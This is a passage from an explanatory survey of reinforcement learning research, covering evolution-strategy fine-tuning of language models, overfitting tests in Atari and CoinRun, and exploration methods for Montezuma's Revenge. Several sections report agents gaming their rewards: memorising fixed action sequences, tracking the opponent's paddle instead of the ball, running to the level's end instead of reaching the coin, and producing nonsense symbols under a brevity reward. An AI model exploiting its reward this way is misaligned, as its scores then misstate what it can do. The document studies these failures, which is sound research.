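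Atari is harder to fit into this account. Evolution strategies generally needed only three to ten times as much data as A3C, even though searching the weights of a network with millions of them should be hopeless. Salimans and colleagues had suggested that the number of weights can greatly overstate the difficulty of the problem. The difficulty depends on how many independent things about the policy have to change. Feeding every input into a linear model twice, for example, doubles the number of weights but makes the problem no harder.

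### The question returns with language models

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned language models with billions of weights by searching the weights directly, using only 30 noisy copies per round. Salimans and colleagues had used populations of around 10,000 for far smaller networks, so the number of weights alone does not determine whether such a search is practical.

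The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. From 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example, it can make 950 as $100 \times (6+3) + 50$. All the methods used the same number of training evaluations. These are the percentages of puzzles solved for four of the seven models:

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
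| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

In another test, which rewarded short answers, models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to produce nonsense symbols unless the researchers penalised them for moving far from the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies didn't do this even without a penalty, and their rewards varied much less over four runs. Qiu and colleagues think this is because evolution strategies add noise once per answer instead of at every token. The team ran the competing methods itself, though it tuned them separately for each model and used the same settings for evolution strategies throughout. One arithmetic puzzle and one test of brevity are too narrow to show that evolution strategies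 would do better in general.

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) removed even the repeated updates. Their method, RandOpt, makes up to 5,000 noisy copies of a pretrained model, scores each on a small set of problems, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers to new problems by vote. With equal training computation, it matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies in most settings. However, in the main comparison PPO and GRPO gave only one answer per problem while RandOpt combined 50, and voting improved the other methods too.

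Random guessing can succeed only if good solutions are common near the starting point. If a share $p$ of the noisy copies are better than the original, the chance of finding at least one in $N$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

With 5,000 tries, the chance of finding a better copy is over 99% if one copy in a thousand is better, but about one in 200,000 if only one in a billion is. Gan and Isola measured the share of better copies directly and found that it rose with model size. RandOpt achieved almost nothing on networks without pretraining and failed on a small GPT-2 model, but began to work well at around 1.5 billion weights.

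The effect also appeared in a small network that predicts the next point on a curve. Before training, small random changes to the network barely affected its predictions. After it had learned many kinds of curve, such as waves, straight lines and steps, the same small changes produced copies that continued a curve in many different ways, and some continued a straight line correctly. After pretraining, small changes could produce many useful behaviours, so the search only had to select one.

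Some of those changes are shallow. Gan and Isola found that 19 points of RandOpt's 86.7% score on school-level word problems came from problems the original model had solved but written in the wrong format, while 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. A large part of GRPO's gain also came from correcting the format.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) soon tested a cruder baseline against RandOpt in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*. After reproducing RandOpt's gains, they kept its selection and voting but made the copies differ without changing the model's weights. For each copy, they drew a fixed random number for every token in the vocabulary and added it to the model's score for that token, which biased the copy slightly towards some words over others. With 1,000 copies, this raised a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3% on a set of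 competition mathematics problems. RandOpt reached 74.7% with the same number of copies and 80.7% with 5,000.

Sampling 50 answers from the unchanged model and taking a vote reached 77.7%, with no selection. For strong models, then, most of RandOpt's gain comes from voting on varied answers. Selection matters more for weak models, whose bad copies would otherwise make the vote less accurate. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out that specialised models lie close to the pretrained weights, but RandOpt's scores are no longer much evidence that they do.

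A good starting point can therefore help crude search in two ways. The model may already produce the right answer often enough for voting to find it, or a small change may bring out an ability the model learned in pretraining. The experiment by Morris and colleagues, in which RL raised a model's score by training only 13 numbers, fits the second explanation. In both cases, most of the learning has happened before the search begins. RandOpt's gains levelled off as Gan and Isola tried more copies and larger models. They suggest that much larger gains may require searching farther from the pretrained weights, where good solutions could again be too rare to find by guessing.

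## Tests of overfitting in Atari and other games

Experiments with random search showed that some standard tasks were easier than they looked. Other researchers doubted that agents had learned the games they scored well on. An agent *overfits* when it does well in the situations it practised but badly in similar new ones. In supervised learning, researchers check for this with examples they kept out of training. On Atari, they usually reported an agent's score on the same game it had trained on, even when they had followed Bellemare and colleagues' proposal to tune the method on other games.

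### High scores from a memorised sequence

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, so in almost every game the same joystick movements lead to the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated the consequences with a program called the Brute. It records the action sequences it has tried and their scores, then repeats the best one, with an occasional random action to look for something better. In an earlier comparison, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

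To make memorised sequences fail, Machado and colleagues introduced *sticky actions*. If the agent chooses action $a$ at step $t$, the game carries out

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

where $A_{t-1}$ is the action it carried out at the previous step. They recommended $\varsigma = 0.25$. A new action then takes effect at once three times out of four, and arrives three or more steps late only about 1.6% of the time ($0.25^3$). A player who watches the screen can correct for that, but a memorised sequence soon falls out of step with the game. These are average scores after 50 million frames of training:

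| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky actions | DQN | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beat DQN on two of the five games, but lost that lead when sticky actions were added. DQN learned about as well with or without sticky actions, so it didn't need a fixed sequence. Many researchers had been starting each test game with a random number of idle steps, but after those steps the game was as predictable as before. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for deep RL, had sticky actions on by default.

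### Mazes with scrambled rewards

A neural network can also memorise in a way that sticky actions don't expose. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built mazes in which an agent collects objects that add points and avoids objects that subtract them. The maximum score in every maze was 2.1. They trained agents with A3C on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and tested them on new ones.

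The best agents scored 2.1 on their training mazes, regardless of how many they trained on. On new mazes of the simplest kind, they averaged −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000. The training score therefore didn't indicate whether an agent could handle a new maze.

The researchers then scrambled the rewards by giving every object in each training maze an even chance of switching between good and bad. The object kept that value whenever the maze came up again. Nothing learned in one maze could help in another, so an agent could score well only by memorising. The best agents still averaged 2.0 on 1,000 scrambled mazes and 1.2 on 10,000, but about −0.1 on new mazes.

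Adding sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action, to the training mazes barely lowered the scores of overfitted agents. A repeated action puts the agent only slightly off its route, and the network can usually correct for that. Training with sticky actions also didn't prevent agents from memorising the mazes.

Networks with convolution scored higher on new mazes than networks without it. The scores were 2.0 with convolution and 1.6 without it after training on 1,000 mazes, and 2.1 and 1.9 after training on 10,000. As with image classifiers, the structure built in by convolution helped most when there was little training data.

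Zhang and colleagues didn't regard all overfitting as a defect. A person can take months to learn to ride a bicycle with reversed steering, because the old skill is so specialised. But people notice when such a skill fails and can then start relearning it.

### How many levels are enough?

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI measured how the gap in performance between practised and new levels changes with the amount of variety in training. In their game, CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching any obstacles. A program generates the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited.

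They trained agents with PPO for 256 million steps, using either DQN's small network or a larger one from IMPALA, a DeepMind system. These are the percentages of levels solved, averaged over five runs:

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
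| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, the larger network's success rate was 33 percentage points lower on new levels than on the ones it had trained on. With 4,000 the gap was under 2 points, and with unlimited levels it disappeared. Other games needed more training levels. In randomly generated mazes, agents trained on 16,000 levels solved 99% of those but only 87% of new ones, and the gap closed at about 128,000 training levels.

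Standard remedies from supervised learning, such as penalising large weights or covering random patches of the image, also reduced overfitting. On CoinRun, making the agent's actions more random helped more, although similar measures had done little in Zhang's mazes. According to Cobbe and colleagues, *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also found that more varied training helped in continuous control.

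### Small changes to Atari games

Many Atari cartridges came with alternative modes, which the manufacturers designed for human players decades before deep RL. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained DQN with sticky actions on the default mode of four games for 50 million frames, then tested it on other modes. For comparison, they trained new agents directly on each of those modes for the same number of frames.

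| Game and change | Agent trained on the default mode | Agent trained on this mode |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, some cars change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway, faster and heavier traffic | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Hero, starts at level 5 | 82 | 1,425 |
| Breakout, hidden bricks | 43 | 68 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 754 |

In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road as many times as possible. The agent made about 31 crossings in the default mode but almost none in heavier traffic, where repeating the best single action throughout would have scored 5. During training, its scores in the heavier traffic rose at first and then fell as it adapted to the particular traffic in which it trained.

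Training on the default mode could still help in the new one. Farebrother and colleagues trained another network on the default mode with measures against overfitting, then continued its training in the heavier traffic for 50 million frames. It reached 25.4, while a network trained only in the heavier traffic reached just 7.5 after 100 million frames. The researchers had no success on these games with meta-learning, the remedy that had excited Irpan and Kurenkov.

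Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested smaller changes in a rebuilt version of Amidar, a game in which the player fills in the lines of a grid by walking along them while avoiding five enemies. When they filled in one line before the game began, an improved DQN agent earned about a tenth of its usual reward, even though it had less of the level left to finish. When they filled in up to four lines, or moved the player's starting position, the agent often stood still until the game ended.

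New agents trained on those two kinds of change earned 77% and 90% of the normal reward, so the altered games weren't much harder. The original agent, however, had trained with the same start and the same enemy movements every time. Beginning each training game with 50 random actions nearly doubled its reward in the altered games. Varied starts had similarly helped Rajeswaran and colleagues' simulated robots.

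### Easier games and lower scores

A lower score on a harder version of a game doesn't prove that the agent learned the wrong thing, so more recent tests make games easier. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) altered games by overwriting the emulator's memory while it ran, which could stop the cars in Freeway or remove the monkeys from Kangaroo.

Their clearest example is Pong, in which each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer's paddle follows the height of the ball, so an agent can position itself by watching its opponent instead of the ball. The researchers made the opponent stand still after each return. The average score of agents trained with PPO fell from 16.0 to −12.6, on a scale from −21 to 21, while agents trained against this opponent scored 18.1. A map of the pixels that affect the agent's choices, the usual way to see what a network relies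 on, had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agent seemed to be playing properly.

Two of their other results are less clear evidence of overfitting. Agents scored zero on Donkey Kong without barrels and on Kangaroo without enemies, but so did agents trained on those versions. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the agents had never received a reward for reaching the end of the level, which makes this a failure to find a rare reward rather than overfitting.

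In a larger trial, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested six deep RL algorithms, from DQN to recent variants of it, on about 30 variations of 17 games (*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*). The agents had trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions. All six scored lower overall on the variations than on the original games.

The researchers also recruited more than 120 people online. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 altered games, fell slightly on Bank Heist, and fell more on Ms. Pac-Man, which had a different maze. IMPALA, the most robust of the deep RL agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15.

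This comparison favours people. The researchers picked variations on which most agents had already done badly and on which they expected people to do well, so the 15 games can't show how common such failures are. People also played the altered version last, after more practice. Across the full set of variations, IMPALA's average dropped but stayed above that of expert human players.

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels, as Schema Networks did. Changes of colour hardly affected them, and the best type of agent lost less than 30% of its score on 9 of the 15 games. Most changes to how a game worked still caused large drops. An agent that knows where the objects are can still rely on the wrong one, as with the paddle in Pong.

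The title goes further than the experiment can support, and a footnote defines "intelligence" narrowly, as the ability to adapt to simplifications like these. The researchers also cite their results as evidence against the thesis of "Reward Is Enough". But Silver and his co-authors were writing about a rich environment, and each of these agents had trained on only one Atari game.

### Who supplies the variety?

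Defenders of deep RL can reply that the fault lay in the narrow training rather than in the agents. The CoinRun results support this, since the gap between training and test performance closed without any new idea about objects or rules. In 2020 Cobbe and other OpenAI researchers extended the approach to Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, and again found that agents overfitted to small sets of levels and needed many more to generalise.

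Roboticists use the same remedy under the name *domain randomisation*. In 2017 Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects in simulated pictures with random colours, lighting and camera angles. The pictures varied so much that real photographs were just one more variation, and the network could locate objects in them without having trained on any real photographs. That was supervised learning, but engineers have since used the method with RL to train walking robots and OpenAI's robot hand.

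The designer of a set of training levels still has to decide what varies among them. CoinRun's levels differed in many ways, but the coin was always at the far right. Delfosse and colleagues describe later work showing that agents had learned to run to the end of the level, not to get the coin. Adding more levels of the same kind can't correct this, because running to the end and getting the coin earn the same reward in all of them. A designer can vary the coin's position, but only if they think of the problem.

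CoinRun's test levels also came from the same generator as its training levels. Cobbe and colleagues mention another study in which agents' success on levels designed by people depended strongly on the generator used in training. So an agent that does as well on the test levels as on the training levels has shown that it can handle new levels from a familiar generator, which is less than general intelligence would require.

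Pretraining on text draws on a much broader source than game levels, which someone has to design. An agent built on a language model starts with descriptions of roads, cars and thousands of games, whereas DQN started Freeway with random weights. The Atari and CoinRun experiments show that agents trained narrowly learn narrow skills, but none of them tested an agent pretrained this way. Broad pretraining might remove that limit or only make unfamiliar situations rarer.

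These possibilities are hard to tell apart because researchers can no longer be sure what a model hasn't been trained on. A language model may well have been trained on a guide to Freeway, but it is less likely to have been trained on one for a version in which all the cars have stopped. Altered games therefore remain useful for testing newer systems.

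## Montezuma's Revenge and the problem of rare rewards

Agents that overfitted on Freeway or Pong had collected plenty of reward to learn from. Rewards are much rarer in Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game on which DeepMind's 2015 agent scored 0%, so agents run into trouble much earlier in learning. The player guides an explorer through an underground maze of rooms full of traps, picking up keys and treasure and opening doors. Even a player who makes no mistakes can go hundreds of steps between rewards.

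To reach the key in the first room, the explorer has to climb down a ladder, get down a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a moving skull and climb a third ladder. The game gives no points until the explorer has the key.

Suppose this took only ten choices, and a player acting at random got each one right one time in four. The chance of getting all ten right would be

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

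or about one success in a million tries. With five more choices it would be one in a billion. The real room is a little more forgiving, since many different sequences of joystick movements lead to the key. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, report that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

Until the agent receives its first reward, it has nothing to learn from. In Q-learning, the value estimates all settle at zero if every reward is zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer the ladder to the skull. A policy gradient multiplies each adjustment by the return, so a return of zero leaves the policy unchanged.

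Agents do occasionally find the key, though. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that a random agent leaves the first room every few million steps, so the early failures may not have been caused by poor exploration. By 2018, several algorithms with no special exploration method could reliably score about 2,500.

Agents struggled partly because they gave distant rewards so little weight. With the usual discount factor of 0.99, a reward 300 steps away counts for 5% of its value, but with 0.999 it counts for 74%. Burda and colleagues' agent did much better when they raised the discount factor to 0.999 for the game's points.

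### Rewarding the agent for novelty

Many researchers tried an *exploration bonus*, an extra reward for reaching situations the agent has rarely seen. In a small maze, the program can count the visits $N$ to each place and add a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$. On Atari this doesn't work directly, because the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same screen twice, so nearly every count would be zero.

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate. Their program includes a model that gives each screen a probability, based on the screens so far. Let $\rho$ be that probability just before the model learns from a screen, and $\rho'$ the probability just after. If the model were simply counting, the probability would rise from $N/n$ to $(N+1)/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the total number of screens. Solving for the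 count that fits the actual rise gives the *pseudo-count*:

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

A screen's pseudo-count is about 1.9 if one more look raises its probability from 2% to 3%, and about 20 if one more look raises it from 20% to 20.8%. The bonus was $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}$, which is 0.5 for a completely new screen, 0.036 for a pseudo-count of 1.9 and 0.011 for a pseudo-count of 20.

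With this bonus, a DQN-style agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level within 50 million frames. One run reached 6,600 points by 100 million frames, at a time when most published agents averaged close to zero. Bellemare and colleagues also tested A3C on 60 games with and without the bonus. It failed to beat random play by at least 50% on 15 games without the bonus and on 10 with it.

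But a new screen doesn't always teach the agent anything useful. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) describes a small environment in which an agent can either inspect an alarm or keep running a display whose changing readings provide no evidence about the world. Over any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximizes the pseudo-count bonus skips the inspection.

### Learning the game backwards

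Salimans and Chen removed most of the need to explore. They played the game using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes, and recorded one game of about 15 minutes that scored 71,500 points. Their agent began each attempt near the end of this recording, where it needed only a few correct actions to earn a reward. Once at least 20% of attempts matched the demonstrator's score from that point, the program moved the start back a little, and it repeated this until the agent was playing the whole game without the recording. Popov and colleagues had used a similar method to teach a robot arm to stack bricks.

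They illustrate the benefit with an agent walking along a cliff. At each of $N$ steps it chooses between two actions, one of which sends it over the edge, and the only reward is at the end. Random play takes on the order of $2^N$ steps to reach the reward, while working backwards from the end takes on the order of $N^2$. For a walk of 20 steps, that is about a million steps compared with 400.

The trained agent scored 74,500 on Montezuma's Revenge, the highest published result at the time, partly by collecting diamonds that its demonstrators had missed. Training took 50 billion frames, or about 26 years of play. When Salimans and Chen tested the agent with sticky actions, its average score fell to 10,000. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) also reports that some runs never converged and that the method failed on two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

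OpenAI concluded that exploration was harder than learning in games like this one. The experiment supports that, because PPO, an ordinary RL algorithm, could learn the game once people had done the exploring and shown it where the rewards were.

### Predicting a random network

Burda and colleagues used no demonstration. In *random network distillation*, one neural network has random weights that never change, and turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network trains on the screens the agent has visited and tries to produce the same numbers. The bonus is its squared error:

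$$i_t = \left\lVert \hat f(s_t) - f(s_t) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $f$ is the fixed network, $\hat f$ is the learning network, and $s_t$ is the current screen. The learning network predicts the fixed network's output well on familiar screens and badly on new ones, so its error measures novelty.

An agent that earns a bonus for failing to predict the next screen can get stuck in front of anything random, such as a television showing static. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, and it occurred in Montezuma's Revenge. With sticky actions on, an agent rewarded for errors in predicting the game's next state kept moving between two rooms, because it could not predict whether its next step would cross the boundary. It averaged 400 points. Predicting the output of a fixed random network avoids this problem because the output is always the same for the same screen, so the second network can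 eventually learn it.

Agents trained with random network distillation averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for PPO without the exploration bonus and 4,753 for the average human player. The best run visited all 24 rooms, completed the first level once and scored 17,500. Even agents that received only the bonus, and not the game's points, found more than half the rooms, because picking up keys let them reach new places. Burda and colleagues trained all the agents with sticky actions.

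Agents trained with their method still couldn't plan far ahead. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To finish the level, the player must save two keys for the last two doors and give up the immediate points for opening easier ones. The agents rarely did this.

Randomness also remained a problem. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) reports that BYOL-Explore, a later method based on prediction errors, explored the game well without sticky actions. With sticky actions and only its bonus to learn from, it stopped making progress almost at once. A version designed to handle chance events explored most of the rooms, though the experiment used only three seeds.

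### Go-Explore

In November 2018, researchers at Uber announced scores far above all of these. In *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) argued that a basic weakness of bonuses is that the agent uses them up. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) also lists the fading bonus as one of two serious drawbacks of random network distillation.

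The Uber team used the term *detachment* for an agent's failure to return to areas it has only partly explored. For example, an agent that starts between two mazes might explore half of the western one, then wander by chance into the eastern one and explore all of it. By then, the path back through the western maze is familiar and earns no bonus, and the network may have forgotten the way, so nothing leads the agent back to the unexplored half.

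*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes a related problem called *derailment*. To explore beyond a distant room, an agent must first reach it, but the random actions it takes along the way can lead it off the route. If the route needs 100 exact actions and the agent has a one in ten chance of replacing each with a random one, it will complete the route without any replacements only about once in 38,000 attempts.

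Go-Explore avoids both problems by keeping an archive of places it has reached and repeating these steps:

1. Choose a place from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Return to it without taking any random actions.
3. Explore from there at random.
4. Add any new places to the archive, along with any better routes to old ones.

Each place is a *cell*, a group of similar screens. In the simplest version, the program shrinks each screen to an 11-by-8 greyscale picture with eight levels of brightness, and screens that shrink to the same picture share a cell. The program returns to a cell by loading a saved copy of the game. It solved the first level 45 times faster this way than by replaying the route.

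This exploration uses no neural network. In a second stage, the researchers train a network with Salimans and Chen's backward method, using the best routes as demonstrations. The trained network plays from the screen alone.

### What counted as a solution?

Uber's headline said "solved", and many readers responded, some of them with objections about randomness. Lehman and colleagues added two updates to the announcement within three weeks. The methods had received such different kinds of help that their scores were hard to compare:

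| Method | Help during training | Score without sticky actions | Score with sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-counts | None | 6,600 (best run) | Not reported |
| One demonstration | Human demonstration, saved states | 74,500 | 10,000 |
| Random network distillation | None | Not reported | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore | Saved states | 35,410 | 33,836 |
| Go-Explore with knowledge of the game | Saved states, hand-written code | 469,209 | 281,264 |

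The hand-written code in the last row read the explorer's position, the room, the level and the number of keys from the screen, and the program used them to define its cells. Lehman and colleagues called this knowledge minimal and easy to provide. But it specified which differences between screens mattered, and it raised the average score 13-fold. On Pitfall, where rooms in different places can look identical, Go-Explore found no reward without such knowledge and averaged over 21,000 points with it.

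Sticky actions mattered less than critics might have expected. The first Go-Explore networks had trained without them, and when tested with them, their scores fell to 19,540 without knowledge of the game and 72,543 with it. After the team added sticky actions to the second stage of training, the scores recovered to those in the table. But the exploration stage still used a game with no randomness, where a saved state or a recorded route always worked.

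Uber responded that only the finished policy needs to handle randomness. Engineers usually train robots in simulators, which they can reset at will, so refusing to use resets would make the problem harder for no practical benefit. The team accepted that some tasks have no simulator, so a learner must cope with randomness from the start. They acknowledged that random network distillation still held the record on the version of Montezuma's Revenge with randomness during training. They proposed a separate benchmark for each case.

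Go-Explore is good evidence that rare rewards are manageable when a program can save and reload the state of its environment. It is much weaker evidence that deep RL agents had learned to explore, because the exploration was random search from saved states. The Brute, which scored well on Atari by repeating memorised sequences of actions, had also relied on the games' lack of randomness, though Go-Explore went on to train a network that could cope with randomness.

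A later paper by the Uber team, *First return, then explore* (2020), which *Nature* published in 2021, answered part of the objection. One version of its method learned a policy for returning to cells instead of reloading them, so it could handle randomness throughout training. The highest scores still came from reloading. Given knowledge of the game, the finished networks averaged 1,731,645 points, above the human world record of 1,219,200 that Lehman and colleagues had cited. The exploration stage also found routes with superhuman scores on all 55 Atari games the team tried, but a route that works once in a fixed game still has to be turned into a policy.

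### Whether the progress carried over

DeepMind's Agent57 avoided most of these objections. Badia, Piot and colleagues introduced it in *Agent57* (2020) as the first deep RL agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set, and it used neither demonstrations nor saved states. It received two bonuses for novelty. One rewarded situations that were new within the current game and reset with each game, so it didn't fade over training. The other, based on random network distillation, did fade. The agent learned a range of policies, some mostly for finding novelty and others mostly for scoring points, and another part of the program learned when to use each.

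The human benchmark for Montezuma's Revenge, 4,753 points, is fairly low. It is an average player's score, whereas Lehman and colleagues give an average of 34,900 for human experts. Agent57 also needed tens of billions of frames to pass the benchmark on the last of the 57 games. People need far less practice, partly because they already know what keys and skulls are.

Agent57 showed that one method could handle both rare and frequent rewards, but most work on bonuses had focused on a few hard games, especially Montezuma's Revenge. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested whether those bonuses helped in other games. They added several, including pseudo-counts and random network distillation, to the same agent, Rainbow, so that only the bonus differed.

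Bonuses that raised the score on Montezuma's Revenge did not consistently help on the other games with rare rewards. On games where rewards are easy to find, they often did worse than the older method of taking occasional random actions. The researchers, who included Bellemare, suggested that some of the apparent progress had come from other changes to the agents. Bellemare's own pseudo-counts had seemed to help A3C across Atari games three years earlier.

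Burda and colleagues tested random network distillation on six hard games. It clearly beat plain PPO on Montezuma's Revenge, Venture and Private Eye, but it made little difference on Solaris, was not consistently better on Gravitar, and found no positive reward on Pitfall.

When a whole field works on one game, researchers tend to keep the bonuses, networks and settings that raise its score. The score then partly reflects how well they have tuned their methods to that game, so it is a poorer guide to how well those methods explore in general. Montezuma's Revenge was still a useful test because agents without some new idea did badly on it, but a high score needed to be confirmed on games that nobody had used to develop the method.

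### When every sampled answer is wrong

Rare rewards also hinder the training of language models by RL with verifiable rewards. GRPO compares a model's attempts at a problem with one another, so if all of them are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts will contain no correct answer 99% of the time.

Pretraining makes such groups much less common, but the hardest problems still produce them. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried a remedy on five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. For each model, they sampled up to 256 answers to each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed. They then chose 20 problems, ten that the model solved only after many attempts and ten that it didn't solve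 at all, and briefly trained it on a teacher model's worked solutions. Then they ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated this cycle three times.

The researchers tested the models on three sets of mathematics problems, again with 256 attempts at each problem. The share of problems that a model solved at least once rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. Across the five models, there were 538 cases in which a model failed a problem in all 256 attempts before training, and in 226 of those cases it solved the problem after training.

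Some of those 226 problems may have been solved by luck. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average will still fail all 256 about 37% of the time, and may well succeed on a retest. The total number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, so the models must have failed 38 problems after training that they had solved before. Ordinary RL also did better than the new method on two of the three test sets for one model, Qwen3-8B. Still, luck alone would not explain the large average difference between the two methods. That difference bears on a wider dispute over whether RL can teach language models anything they didn't learn in pretraining.

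The teacher's solutions serve much the same purpose as Salimans and Chen's recorded game, because they bring the model close enough to a reward for RL to reach it. Cai and colleagues also cite work from 2024 that applied the backward method to language models by starting them partway through a line of reasoning and having them finish it. Both methods need an existing solution or a model that can write one. For a problem that nobody has solved, the model must find its first correct answer by searching, as Go-Explore did, and a program must be able to check that the answer is correct.

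## Comparisons with how people learn games

Most people who see a key in Montezuma's Revenge try to get it, although the game gives no points for moving towards it. Some cognitive scientists took behaviour like this to suggest that an agent could match a person's score without learning what the person had learned. Lake, Ullman and colleagues made this case in detail in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016).

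"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" contrasts two views of learning. In pattern recognition, a system finds features that predict a label or a reward. In model building, it works out what causes what, and can then explain events, imagine other possible events and plan. The paper argues that DQN learned by pattern recognition and that people learn mostly by building models.

People also bring prior knowledge to a new game. Infants expect objects to be solid and to persist, and understand that other people have goals. A child watching someone play a new game can therefore guess what the figure on the screen is trying to get or avoid. People also build new ideas out of parts of old ones, and each task they learn makes the next one easier. Lake and colleagues wanted machines to have these abilities. Unlike Marcus, they took no firm position on whether the abilities had to be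 innate, and they thought future neural networks might have them.

### 924 hours of Frostbite

Their main example was the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. Each jump onto a fresh floe adds a piece, and the player must reach the finished igloo before time runs out.

DeepMind's professional tester practised for about two hours. DQN trained for 200 million frames, or 924 hours of play, and replayed each frame about eight times from memory, but it scored less than 10% as much as the tester. A later version with better replay reached 83% of the tester's score. It had reached 46% after 231 hours of play and under 3.5% after two hours, compared with about 1.5% for random play.

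Two of the researchers then tried the game themselves. After watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube, they scored 7,810 and 6,710 within 20 minutes of practice, compared with the tester's average of 4,335. The test was informal, based on single games by two people with an interest in the result. The choice of game also favored their argument, since DQN had reached human level on 29 of the 49 games but not on Frostbite.

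Lake and colleagues' other challenge concerned switching goals rather than learning speed. They listed new goals for someone who already plays Frostbite, such as getting the lowest possible score, beating a friend by only a little, touching every ice floe exactly once, or dying as quickly as possible. DQN would need retraining for each one because its action values fit only one reward. A player who knows how the floes move and that water is deadly can use that knowledge for any goal. Lake and colleagues conjectured that people could switch goals with little or no practice, but they didn't test this.

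### The first fifteen minutes

Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, collected data from more players. They recruited people online, gave each one a game they had never played, told them only which keys to use, and asked them to play for at least 15 minutes. People outscored a fully trained successor to DQN on two of the four games, Frostbite (71 players) and Venture (18), but the agent outscored people on the other two, Amidar and Stargunner (19 players each).

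People beat random play within the first minute on all four games. Within a few minutes they passed the agent's score after 115 hours. They reached the professional tester's level on three of the games in the time allowed. The comparison with the tester slightly favors the players, because the researchers plotted each player's best score so far, while the tester's score was an average.

They also varied what people knew before their first game of Frostbite:

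| Condition | Players | Average score in first game | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal game | 71 | 356 | 167–545 |
| Animals blurred | 63 | 417 | 216–618 |
| Watched a good player for about 90 seconds | 72 | 1,144 | 683–1,605 |
| Read the game's manual | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144–2,552 |

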